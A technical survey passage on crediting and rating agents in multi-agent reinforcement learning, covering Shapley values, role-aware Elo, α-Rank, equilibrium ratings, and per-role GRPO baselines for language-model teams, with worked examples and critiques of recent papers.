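The value also depends on whether the remaining agents may adapt when the medic is removed. An attacker trained beside a medic may charge into enemy fire because it expects healing. If it does this alone and earns only 2, while another policy could have earned 4, the Shapley values become 6 and 4. The medic gains a point of credit even though the full team plays the same way. A researcher should therefore decide in advance whether to allow adaptation.

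Redundancy affects removal more severely. Suppose the team has two medics and either is enough for the team to score 10. Removing one leaves the score unchanged, so both appear worthless, although removing both would lower it by 6 points. The Shapley value gives each medic 1 and the attacker 8.

Calculating exact Shapley values requires the return of every possible group of agents, which means 1,024 groups for ten agents and over a million for twenty. Earlier methods trained networks to estimate these returns. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes learning so many estimates as notoriously unstable and proposes learning shares that satisfy the Shapley value's defining properties instead of calculating them from the formula.

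*A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) uses Shapley values to train policies. It emphasises that in "convex" games, where an agent adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one, no group could earn more on its own than the sum of its members' Shapley values. The attacker, for example, gets 7 but could earn only 4 alone. This gives people a good reason to accept the division, but it matters less for robots, which can't leave the team.

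Some recent work also uses the name loosely. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language models in which a planner directs several workers. To avoid the computation that full Shapley values require, it credits each worker with the result with that worker minus the result without it. The paper presents this as an approximation, but it is the removal measure, which would give 10 and 6 in the example above. The planner receives a fraction of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero. Workers who rescue a bad plan may therefore raise the planner's credit.

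### Contribution and quality in a role

Even a perfect measure of contribution doesn't show how well an agent does its job. To find out, we can replace each agent with the best available policy for the same role. For example, the best available attacker might raise the team's return from 10 to 14, while the best available medic might raise it only to 10.5.

| | Attacker | Medic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if removed | 10 | 6 |
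| Shapley value | 7 | 3 |
| Gain from the best available policy for the role | 4 | 0.5 |

The attacker contributes more by the measures in the first two rows, but the medic is closer to the best its role allows. If the team has to lose an agent, the relevant figure is the loss from removal. A researcher with time to retrain only one agent would do better to retrain the attacker, which has 4 points to gain (last row). Someone who treated the Shapley values as measures of quality would retrain the medic instead and gain half a point at most.

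The gain from replacing one agent may also depend on which others have been replaced. Suppose after the researcher installs the better attacker, switching to the better medic raises the return from 14 to 17, because the new attacker takes more risks and needs more healing. The original medic's room for improvement has grown from 0.5 points to 3, though its policy hasn't changed. An agent's distance from the best in its role, like its contribution, depends on its teammates, so the researcher has to measure it again after every change to the team.

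The team may be stuck at a poor Nash equilibrium even if no agent can gain from a new policy, as in the earlier game where the team earns 1 instead of 10. The "best available" policy is also only the best one that someone has found, so a gap of 0.5 may mean that the medic is excellent or that the search for alternatives was weak.

### Candidates for the same role

The same procedure can compare finished policies. To choose a medic, the researcher tests each candidate with the same partners against the same opponents. The choice of partners can decide the result, as with these two invented candidates:

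| | Return with a strong attacker | Return with a weak attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Medic 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Medic 2 | 8 | 6 |

Medic 1 averages 6 and medic 2 averages 7 across one strong attacker and one weak one. If the test set contains three copies of the strong attacker, medic 1 averages 8 and medic 2 averages 7.5. The ranking reverses although neither medic has changed. Saying that medic 1 is better is therefore incomplete without listing the partners and how often each one appears.

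*Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) describes a simple design for a two-sided game. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the villagers try to identify them through discussion and votes. The researchers first fixed the werewolves' strategy and tried four strategies for the villagers, then fixed the villagers' strategy and varied the werewolves'. Each strategy is therefore compared only with others for the same role.

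The experiment used 30 matches for each of the eight combinations. At a win rate near 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points for one combination and 13 for the difference between two, so the design can detect only large effects. Reducing the standard error of a difference to 3 points would take about 550 matches per combination.

### One Elo list for unequal sides

Many leaderboards ignore the role and give each player a single Elo rating. Elo predicts that player A will beat player B with probability

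$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

The Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model in another unit, with one point of Bradley-Terry score equal to about 174 Elo points. It assumes that a single number describes a player's strength whichever side it plays.

Suppose the attacking side wins two thirds of games between equally good players. If player A attacks in 80% of its games against an equally good player B, it wins $0.8 \times 2/3 + 0.2 \times 1/3 = 60\%$ of them. Elo then puts A 70 points ahead of B, only because A attacked more often.

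In *RuleSmith* (2026), a project that uses language models to balance the rules of games, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a strategy game between an empire and nomads. Whichever model played the nomads won 55% of the games. Testing only one assignment of roles would have made the model playing the nomads look stronger, and swapping the roles would have reversed the result. These were single evaluations and the differences are small, so even the advantage of the nomads is uncertain.

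*Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) corrects for unequal sides with a fixed rating bonus. In its game, civilians beat equally skilled undercover agents two thirds of the time, an advantage of $400 \log_{10} 2 \approx 120$ Elo points. The system therefore adds 120 points to the civilian side when it calculates the expected result, so a model gains fewer points for beating an equally rated opponent as a civilian than as an undercover agent.

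One bonus is enough only if every player benefits equally from the easier side. *SocialGym* (2026) suggests that language models don't. It estimates separate ratings for the deceptive side and the majority side in six games with hidden roles. The gap between a model's two ratings exceeded 100 points in 37 of 60 cases, with a median of 190. A 190-point lead corresponds to winning 75% of games. In Chameleon, every model rated higher on the deceptive side, by 52 to 540 points. Random play already favours that side by 200 points, so the models' play accounts for only 138 points of the average 338-point gap.

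Separate ratings for each role can also show a weakness that an average hides. *Game Arena* (2026) warns that Elo mixes a model's skill at Werewolf with the win rates of the roles it is assigned, and breaks each model's rating down by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning had negative scores as the Seer, a villager with private information about other players. The paper suggests they had difficulty sharing this information without attracting suspicion.

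### α-Rank

With many candidates for every role, it isn't obvious which partners and opponents to test against. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, let the candidates settle this through simulated evolution. Each role has its own population, say 50 copies of a medic policy and 50 copies of an attacker policy. Occasionally one copy switches to a different candidate for its role. Copies then imitate others in their own population, and one with payoff $f$ adopts the policy of another with payoff $f'$ with probability

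$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(f' - f)}}.$$

This has the form of the Bradley-Terry formula, but it compares medics only with medics. The constant $\alpha$ controls how strongly payoffs influence the choice. The newcomer either takes over its population or dies out before another appears. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure every role's payoff for each combination of candidates.
2. Calculate how likely each change of a single candidate is to take over.
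3. Calculate what share of the time the populations spend in each combination in the long run.
4. Rank the combinations by these shares.

Omidshafiei and colleagues repeat the calculation with larger values of $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing. They use a single population only for symmetric games, in which players have the same options and swapping their strategies swaps their payoffs. This condition is close to the definition of interchangeable agents, so α-Rank pools players only where the homogeneity assumption holds.

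In games with unequal roles, α-Rank ranks combinations of candidates, since a candidate may be good only with certain others. In one of the paper's examples, a couple want to spend the evening together but disagree about whether to go to the opera or the cinema. α-Rank gives half the time to each of the two outcomes in which they go together and almost none to those in which they go separately. Whether the opera is a good choice for one of them depends on what the other chooses.

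For a team with one shared return, the method adds surprisingly little. If a change of candidate raises the return by $\Delta$, the chance that it takes over is $e^{(m-1)\alpha\Delta}$ times the chance that the reverse change does, where $m$ is the size of the population. It follows that the long-run share of a combination $c$ is

$$P(c) \propto e^{(m-1)\,\alpha\, J(c)}.$$

Ranking the combinations by these shares gives the same order as ranking them by team return, which the researcher already knows from step 1. α-Rank is more useful when the team has opponents or its members have different payoffs. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) applies it to games with many steps.

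The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of roles. With four candidates per role, the paper's poker games had 64 combinations for three players and 256 for four, and six roles would give 4,096. The time to compute the ranking grows with the cube of this number, but measuring the payoffs is often the greater burden.

### Ratings based on an equilibrium

Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, rate individual candidates for each role. Let $G_p(a_p, a_{-p})$ be the payoff to role $p$ when it uses candidate $a_p$ and the other roles use $a_{-p}$, and let $q$ be a probability distribution over combinations. The rating is

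$$r_p(a_p) = \sum_{a_{-p}} G_p(a_p, a_{-p})\; q(a_{-p} \mid a_p),$$

the candidate's average payoff with the partners and opponents that $q$ pairs it with.

If all combinations are equally likely, this is a plain average, which changes when someone adds duplicates to the test set. Marris and colleagues recommend using a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution in which no role could gain by committing to a single candidate in advance. In the two-medic example, the strong attacker earns more with either medic, so it appears nearly all the time in the equilibrium. If we rate both medics with that attacker, medic 1 gets about 10 and medic 2 about 8, however many copies of each attacker the test set contains.

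The two cars in the narrow corridor show why it matters that $q$ can link the roles' choices. The team earns 2 if one car goes and the other waits, 0 if both wait and −1 if both go. A plain average over the other car's choices rates waiting at 1 and going at 0.5. If $q$ instead puts probability 1/2 on each of the two combinations in which one car waits and the other goes, each choice is always paired with the other, so both rate 2. This makes sense because the team needs one car to wait and one to go.

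Marris and colleagues apply the method to football results from the 2018/19 Premier League season, with separate ratings for clubs at home and away. A third "player" picks home or away and scores if the club playing there wins. As expected, home gets the higher rating. Among the away sides, Leicester and Crystal Palace got top ratings although they finished in the middle of the table. They belong to a group of clubs without a clear order, in which Chelsea beat Crystal Palace, Crystal Palace beat Leicester and Leicester beat Chelsea. Equilibrium ratings treat the members of such a cycle as roughly equal.

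This may disappoint someone who wants a winner, but it avoids inventing an order where none exists. A more serious limitation is that the equilibrium describes how well-informed players would choose, which may not be how anyone will use the policies. If a hospital ship's medic will work with weak attackers, medic 2 is the better choice even though medic 1 has the higher rating. When the researcher knows how often a policy will work with each partner, those frequencies are a better basis for the rating than an equilibrium.

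A game may also have several equilibria, which can give different ratings. Marris and colleagues choose the one that spreads probability as evenly as possible. They relax the equilibrium conditions slightly, because a candidate that the equilibrium never uses would otherwise have no rating. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) proposes a rating based on how much a player would gain or lose by switching to the candidate. This rating always exists, is unique and is unaffected by duplicate candidates.

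*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a leaderboard as a game with three roles: two competing models and the prompt they answer. Its simulated example shows that models trained to raise their Elo ratings may specialise in a few skills at the expense of others. Adding redundant prompts doesn't change equilibrium ratings. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* shows a public leaderboard for Werewolf that uses equilibrium ratings.

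### The runs and the return

All these methods require estimating the team return, and detecting small differences takes many episodes. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) points out that researchers rarely know the exact payoffs and have to estimate them from observed play. Suppose the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 4. Detecting the better attacker's 4-point gain with 80% probability takes about 16 episodes with each attacker. Detecting the better medic's 0.5-point gain takes about 1,000 with each medic. Agents already close to the best in their role therefore take the most episodes to assess.

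Starting both versions of the team from the same situations reduces the number of episodes needed. If their returns have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference falls by four fifths, and 200 episodes with each medic are enough.

In a team of ten roles with two candidates each, testing one change at a time requires 11 teams, or 11,000 episodes at 1,000 per team. Testing every combination, as α-Rank does, requires 1,024 teams and about a million episodes. The smaller design is practical in many simulators, but it can't show that a new medic helps only alongside a new attacker.

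Replacement also requires running the altered team. From fixed recordings, a researcher can only estimate what a different medic would have done, and in the field it may be unacceptable to remove the real one. COMA's critic and similar models reduce the number of runs needed, but their predictions must be checked against at least some real replacements.

Finally, the method requires a team return. If nobody can specify one, a reward model fitted to team-level labels could be used instead, and the differences would then be in that model's units. But the model learned from recordings of ordinary teams, so its scores are least reliable for the unusual teams that replacement produces, such as one whose medic stands still throughout.

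## Scoring language-model agents that share a task

Replacing agents one at a time requires many extra runs, which take a lot of compute with teams of language models. Researchers who train such teams often compare each output with others from the same round of training. The rewards are numerical, so nobody has to judge whether the planner did better than the solver. But if the comparison mixes outputs from agents with different roles, it still relies on the homogeneity assumption.

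### One prompt, several answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method that most of this work builds on, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It needs no critic, the extra network that COMA trains to predict returns. The training program samples a group of answers to one prompt, gives each answer a reward $R_i$, and calculates its score, called the advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

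where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose a model attempts a maths problem eight times and earns 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. If two answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives a correct answer a score of +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. On an easier problem with six correct answers, a correct one scores +0.6 and a wrong one −1.7. The group's mean adjusts for the difficulty of the prompt because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the score depends entirely on how an answer compares with others to the same prompt.

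Agents in a team get different prompts even when they work on the same problem. In *SRPO* (2026), the solver's prompt requires a complete derivation and forbids imitating the verifier. The verifier's prompt contains the solvers' drafts and instructions to check their assumptions, formulas and arithmetic. A correct derivation may be much harder to produce than a correct verdict. If the program puts both kinds of response in one group, the group's mean score no longer reflects the difficulty of either prompt.

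Differences between the models themselves seem to matter less. *F-TIS* (2026) uses a modified form of GRPO to train models of different sizes and expertise together, and reports that they converge much as they do when each learns only from its own answers.

### A solver and a checker in one group

In an invented example, a solver earns 1 for a correct solution and succeeds 20% of the time. A checker earns 1 for a correct verdict and succeeds 90% of the time. A group with equal numbers of outputs from each has a mean reward of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.50.

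| | Score of a correct output | Score of a wrong output | Agent's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, pooled baseline | +0.9 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| Checker, pooled baseline | +0.9 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| Solver, own baseline | +2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Checker, own baseline | +0.33 | −3.0 | 0 |

With the pooled baseline, a rare correct solution gets the same score as a routine correct verdict. The solver looks bad on average and the checker looks good, only because solving is harder. With separate baselines, the solver's rare successes and the checker's rare mistakes get the scores furthest from zero.

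This resembles the medic that nearly always ranks below the attacker, but it does less damage. Training multiplies each output's score by the gradient of the output's log-probability, which is the direction that makes the output more likely. Subtracting a constant $b$ from all of an agent's rewards changes the expected result by

$$-b \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = -b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = 0,$$

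because the probabilities always add up to 1. The solver therefore still learns to prefer correct solutions on average, even though most of its scores are negative. GRPO's baseline isn't quite constant, since the program calculates it from the same outputs that it scores, but this matters little in a large group.

Using the pooled mean as the baseline mainly makes the gradients noisier. The noise in an agent's gradient grows roughly with the average squared distance between its rewards and the baseline. For the solver, that average is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$ with its own mean and $0.16 + 0.35^2 \approx 0.28$ with the pooled mean. For the checker, it rises from 0.09 to 0.21. With the pooled mean, the program would need about 1.8 times as many solver outputs and 2.4 times as many checker outputs to estimate the gradients as accurately as with separate means.

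The standard deviation affects the size of the updates. If each agent has its own model, dividing its rewards by a constant does not change the direction of the updates. Optimisers such as Adam adjust for the recent size of the gradients, so a lasting difference in scale matters less than a sudden spike.

If one model plays both roles, however, the standard deviations determine how much each role's success counts. Dividing by 0.4 for the solver and 0.3 for the checker gives a percentage point of checker success a third more weight than a point of solver success. If the checker were right 99% of the time, its standard deviation would be 0.1 and its weight four times the solver's. The team's needs don't justify these weights. Subtracting a separate mean for each role but dividing by a common standard deviation would reduce the noise without favouring the more reliable agent.

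### When the agents share the final reward

The problem disappears if all the agents get the team's final reward and act equally often in every run. If the team succeeds in 40% of its runs, for example, the solver and the checker both have a mean reward of 0.4, so pooling their rewards doesn't change the mean.

*DecArena* (2026) uses shared scores of this kind. It samples eight runs of the same task and gives every decision in a run that run's score. As with other team-level labels, a poor decision in a successful run therefore gets a positive score. Li and colleagues address this weakness by turning the shared reward into separate credit for each role before applying GRPO. But once the roles have different rewards, their averages may differ, and the choice of baseline matters again.

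Even when agents share a reward, a pooled baseline can be wrong for some of them if they act unequally often. Suppose three of five runs succeed, with one call to a search agent in each. The two failed runs call it three times each, because the team keeps looking for information it can't find. The mean reward over the runs is 0.6, but only 3 of the search agent's 9 calls belong to successful runs, so the mean over its calls is 0.33. Subtracting the pooled mean and dividing by the standard deviation over the runs, 0.49, gives the search agent an average score of −0.54. An agent that writes one answer per run averages 0.

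### Separate baselines in Dr. MAS

Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Dr. MAS*. In their search team, a verifier decides whether the team has enough information, a search agent looks for more, and an answer agent writes the final answer. In their maths team, a solver and a verifier go through up to two rounds. Every agent in a run gets the same final reward, 1 or 0, apart from penalties for invalid outputs. Dr. MAS replaces the pooled mean and standard deviation with $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, calculated over all the steps at which agent $k$ acted.

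The table compares the two baselines when the agents share one model and when each has its own. The figures are average accuracy over 16 attempts per question.

| Team and model | Agents' models | Pooled baseline | Own baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Shared | 56.8 | 59.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3-4B | Separate | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Shared | 57.8 | 62.3 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | Separate | 58.1 | 60.7 |
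| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Shared | 34.8 | 36.7 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-3B | Separate | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Shared | 41.5 | 42.5 |
| Search, Qwen2.5-7B | Separate | 28.0 | 43.8 |

Separate baselines did better in all eight comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. The size of the benefit is less clear because the spread between training runs isn't reported. Feng and colleagues report overall gains of 5.6% on maths and 15.2% on search. These are relative increases, equivalent to 3.2 and 5.3 percentage points.

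About three quarters of the search gain comes from the last row, where training with the pooled baseline collapsed and the team stopped calling the search agent. The average gain in the other three search comparisons is 1.8 points. When the 7B agents shared one model, pooling did almost as well, and both teams performed about as well as a single agent trained with GRPO, which scored 42.1. One possible reason is that one agent's negative average score can offset another's positive average in a shared model.

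Feng and colleagues tested each part of the change on the setting that collapsed:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Pooled | 28.0 |
| Own | Pooled | 39.1 |
| Pooled | Own | 42.9 |
| Own | Own | 43.8 |

They suggest that separate standard deviations helped more because the agents' rewards differ more in spread than in average. That explanation is doubtful when nearly all rewards are 0 or 1, since the mean $\mu_k$ then determines the standard deviation, $\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}$. The ablation does show that either change alone prevented most of the damage in this setting. Once the agents had their own standard deviations, using a pooled mean lowered performance by less than a point.

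Their theory traces the collapse to very large gradients. Leaving aside a correlation term that they expect to be small, they show that a pooled baseline multiplies the average squared size of agent $k$'s gradient by

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

For the search agent in the five-run example, this is $(0.222 + 0.071)/0.24 \approx 1.2$, a modest increase. Feng and colleagues define the pooled mean and standard deviation over the runs in a group, and no value in a group of $N$ can be more than $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. Their search groups had five runs, so no pooled score could exceed 2 in size, despite their warning that the factor can grow without limit during training.

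In the run that collapsed, the size of the search agent's gradient rose above 80 before the calculation broke down. The pooled scores can't alone explain such a large spike, but they may have started the problem, with each bad update making the next one worse.

The maths results are also hard to explain by differences between roles. In the workflow Feng and colleagues describe, the solver and the verifier each act once per round, so their average rewards should be nearly equal, apart from penalties. Separate baselines still change the scores, because a two-round run counts twice in them but only once in the pooled baseline. The gain on maths may therefore come from giving longer runs more influence over the baseline.

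### Grouping by agent and turn

*Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about what belongs in a group. In its coding team, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. On the second turn, each agent's prompt includes the results of the first turn, so the same agent's prompts differ between runs. If a group may contain only answers to identical prompts, then from the second turn on, independent runs leave only one answer in each group. That answer's score is also the group's mean, so GRPO has nothing to compare it with.

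To get more answers to the same prompt, AT-GRPO samples four candidate outputs from each agent at each turn. It scores each agent's candidates against each other and continues the run with the best one. For two agents and four turns, this takes $4 \times 2 \times 4 = 32$ outputs, the same as four complete runs, but it follows only one path through the task.

The rewards also differ by role. Each agent receives a team reward plus a local one. The coder's local reward depends mainly on how many reference tests its program passes, while the tester's depends on whether a known correct program passes the tests it writes. The two roles' rewards could easily have different averages, as in the solver and checker example.

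The table shows success rates, in per cent, for teams built on Qwen3-8B. The first three tasks are puzzles and route planning, the next three are coding benchmarks, and the last three are maths benchmarks.

| Task | Untrained team | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 72.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 |
| Sokoban | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 |
| Plan-Path | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 28.0 | 24.2 | 30.3 |
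| APPS | 44.4 | 40.2 | 45.8 |
| CodeContests | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30.0 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| OlympiadBench | 56.5 | 53.2 | 56.8 |

Ordinary GRPO made the team worse than it was without training on all six coding and maths benchmarks. AT-GRPO avoided this, although it beat the untrained team by only about half a point or less on CodeContests and OlympiadBench. Ordinary GRPO did better than AT-GRPO on Plan-Path and about as well on Sudoku. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the two methods tied on APPS, CodeContests and AIME 2025, and AT-GRPO led on the other six tasks by 0.3 to 14 points.

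Zhao and colleagues blame ordinary GRPO's failures on groups that mix different situations, which they say bias the advantages. These advantages are poor estimates of how good each output was for its prompt. But subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on the output doesn't change the expected direction of training, so noise is the more likely cause, especially in groups of four.

The comparison also changes more than the grouping. AT-GRPO continues each run from the best of four candidates, so later training starts from better situations. This could matter a lot in Sokoban, where one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The detailed rewards don't seem to explain the Sokoban result, since AT-GRPO still reached 93% when the agents were rewarded only for success and valid formatting. Isolating the effect of grouping by role would require keeping AT-GRPO's sampling while pooling the two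 agents' scores.

Zhao and colleagues also ran what amounts to the swap test described earlier. They trained a separate 1.7B model for each of the two roles in Plan-Path, where one agent writes code to find a route and the other checks the result and chooses the moves. Both started as copies of the same model, but swapping them after training lowered the success rate from 96% to 6%. The two agents were not interchangeable by the end of training, although part of the drop may reflect the different output formats they had learned.

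Agents with different roles can still learn from each other's data. On OlympiadBench, a shared 1.7B model scored 39.6%, against 35.2% for separate models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent that writes code for maths problems benefits from the other agent's practice in reasoning. On the coding benchmarks, where the roles of writing programs and writing tests are more distinct, separate 1.7B models scored 2.4 points higher on average. Sharing a model is therefore a separate decision from sharing a baseline, and AT-GRPO lets agents share a model without sharing a baseline.

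### Mixed prompts that worked better

In *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found an advantage in groups with different prompts. Their system answers questions using three agents that share one Llama 3.1 8B model. A rewriter turns the question into search queries, a reranker selects useful passages from the results, and an answerer writes the answer. The reward is mainly the final answer's F1 score, which measures its overlap with the correct answer, and the program passes this reward back to the earlier agents.

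Their method, MHGPO, has several ways of forming groups:

- Independent sampling gives each agent one input and samples four outputs from it, so every group has a single prompt.
- Fork-on-first samples four outputs from the rewriter and follows each to a final answer. The reranker and the answerer then each have a group of four outputs to four different inputs.
- Round-robin chooses at random which agent to sample four times. Agents before that point produce one output, which the program compares with outputs for *other questions*.

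Fork-on-first also has a version with extra samples from the answerer. The table gives F1 scores on three benchmarks after training only on HotpotQA.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling (same prompt) | 45.6 | 38.1 | 18.4 |
| Fork-on-first | 49.4 | 39.1 | 21.6 |
| Round-robin | 49.7 | 39.4 | 21.1 |
| Fork-on-first with extra samples | 50.9 | 40.4 | 22.7 |

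The three methods with mixed prompts did better on every benchmark. On HotpotQA, the gap of about 4 points is large compared with the variation over repeated training runs, which was around 0.2 to 0.4 points for the mixed methods. This is good evidence that a group doesn't always need identical prompts, contrary to the reasoning behind AT-GRPO.

The groups that Chen and colleagues call heterogeneous are not evidence for pooling different roles, because they still compare a reranker's output with its other outputs. Pooling the roles would also make little difference in fork-on-first. Each agent acts once per run and gets the same final reward, so the roles' average rewards can differ only through the penalties for badly formatted output.

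Chen and colleagues argue that mixed groups favour runs in which the whole team succeeds, rather than the best local response to one input. They acknowledge that this adds noise, because an answerer that receives useless passages gets a low score however well it works. A simpler explanation for the improvement is that fork-on-first lets the answerer practise on four different sets of passages per question, while independent sampling gives it four attempts at the same set. Keeping fork-on-first's samples but changing the baseline would help separate the two explanations.

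The prompts may also become more alike during training. Chen and colleagues found that the outputs within a group grew more similar as the model improved, so the agents later in the chain received more similar inputs. Mixed groups would then be noisiest at the start of training.

Even with a suitable baseline, training one agent may help the team more than training another. When Chen and colleagues trained only the rewriter, the team's F1 score on HotpotQA rose from 21.5 to 46.2. Training only the answerer raised it to 29.0. MHGPO nevertheless gives each role's average loss the same weight.

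*Compositional RL* (2026) trains one model within a team of models. It puts all of that model's outputs for a question into one group and gives every token equal weight, so questions on which the team calls the model more often have more influence on training. This may be useful if those questions are harder and the model has more to learn from them, but not if the team is repeating itself.
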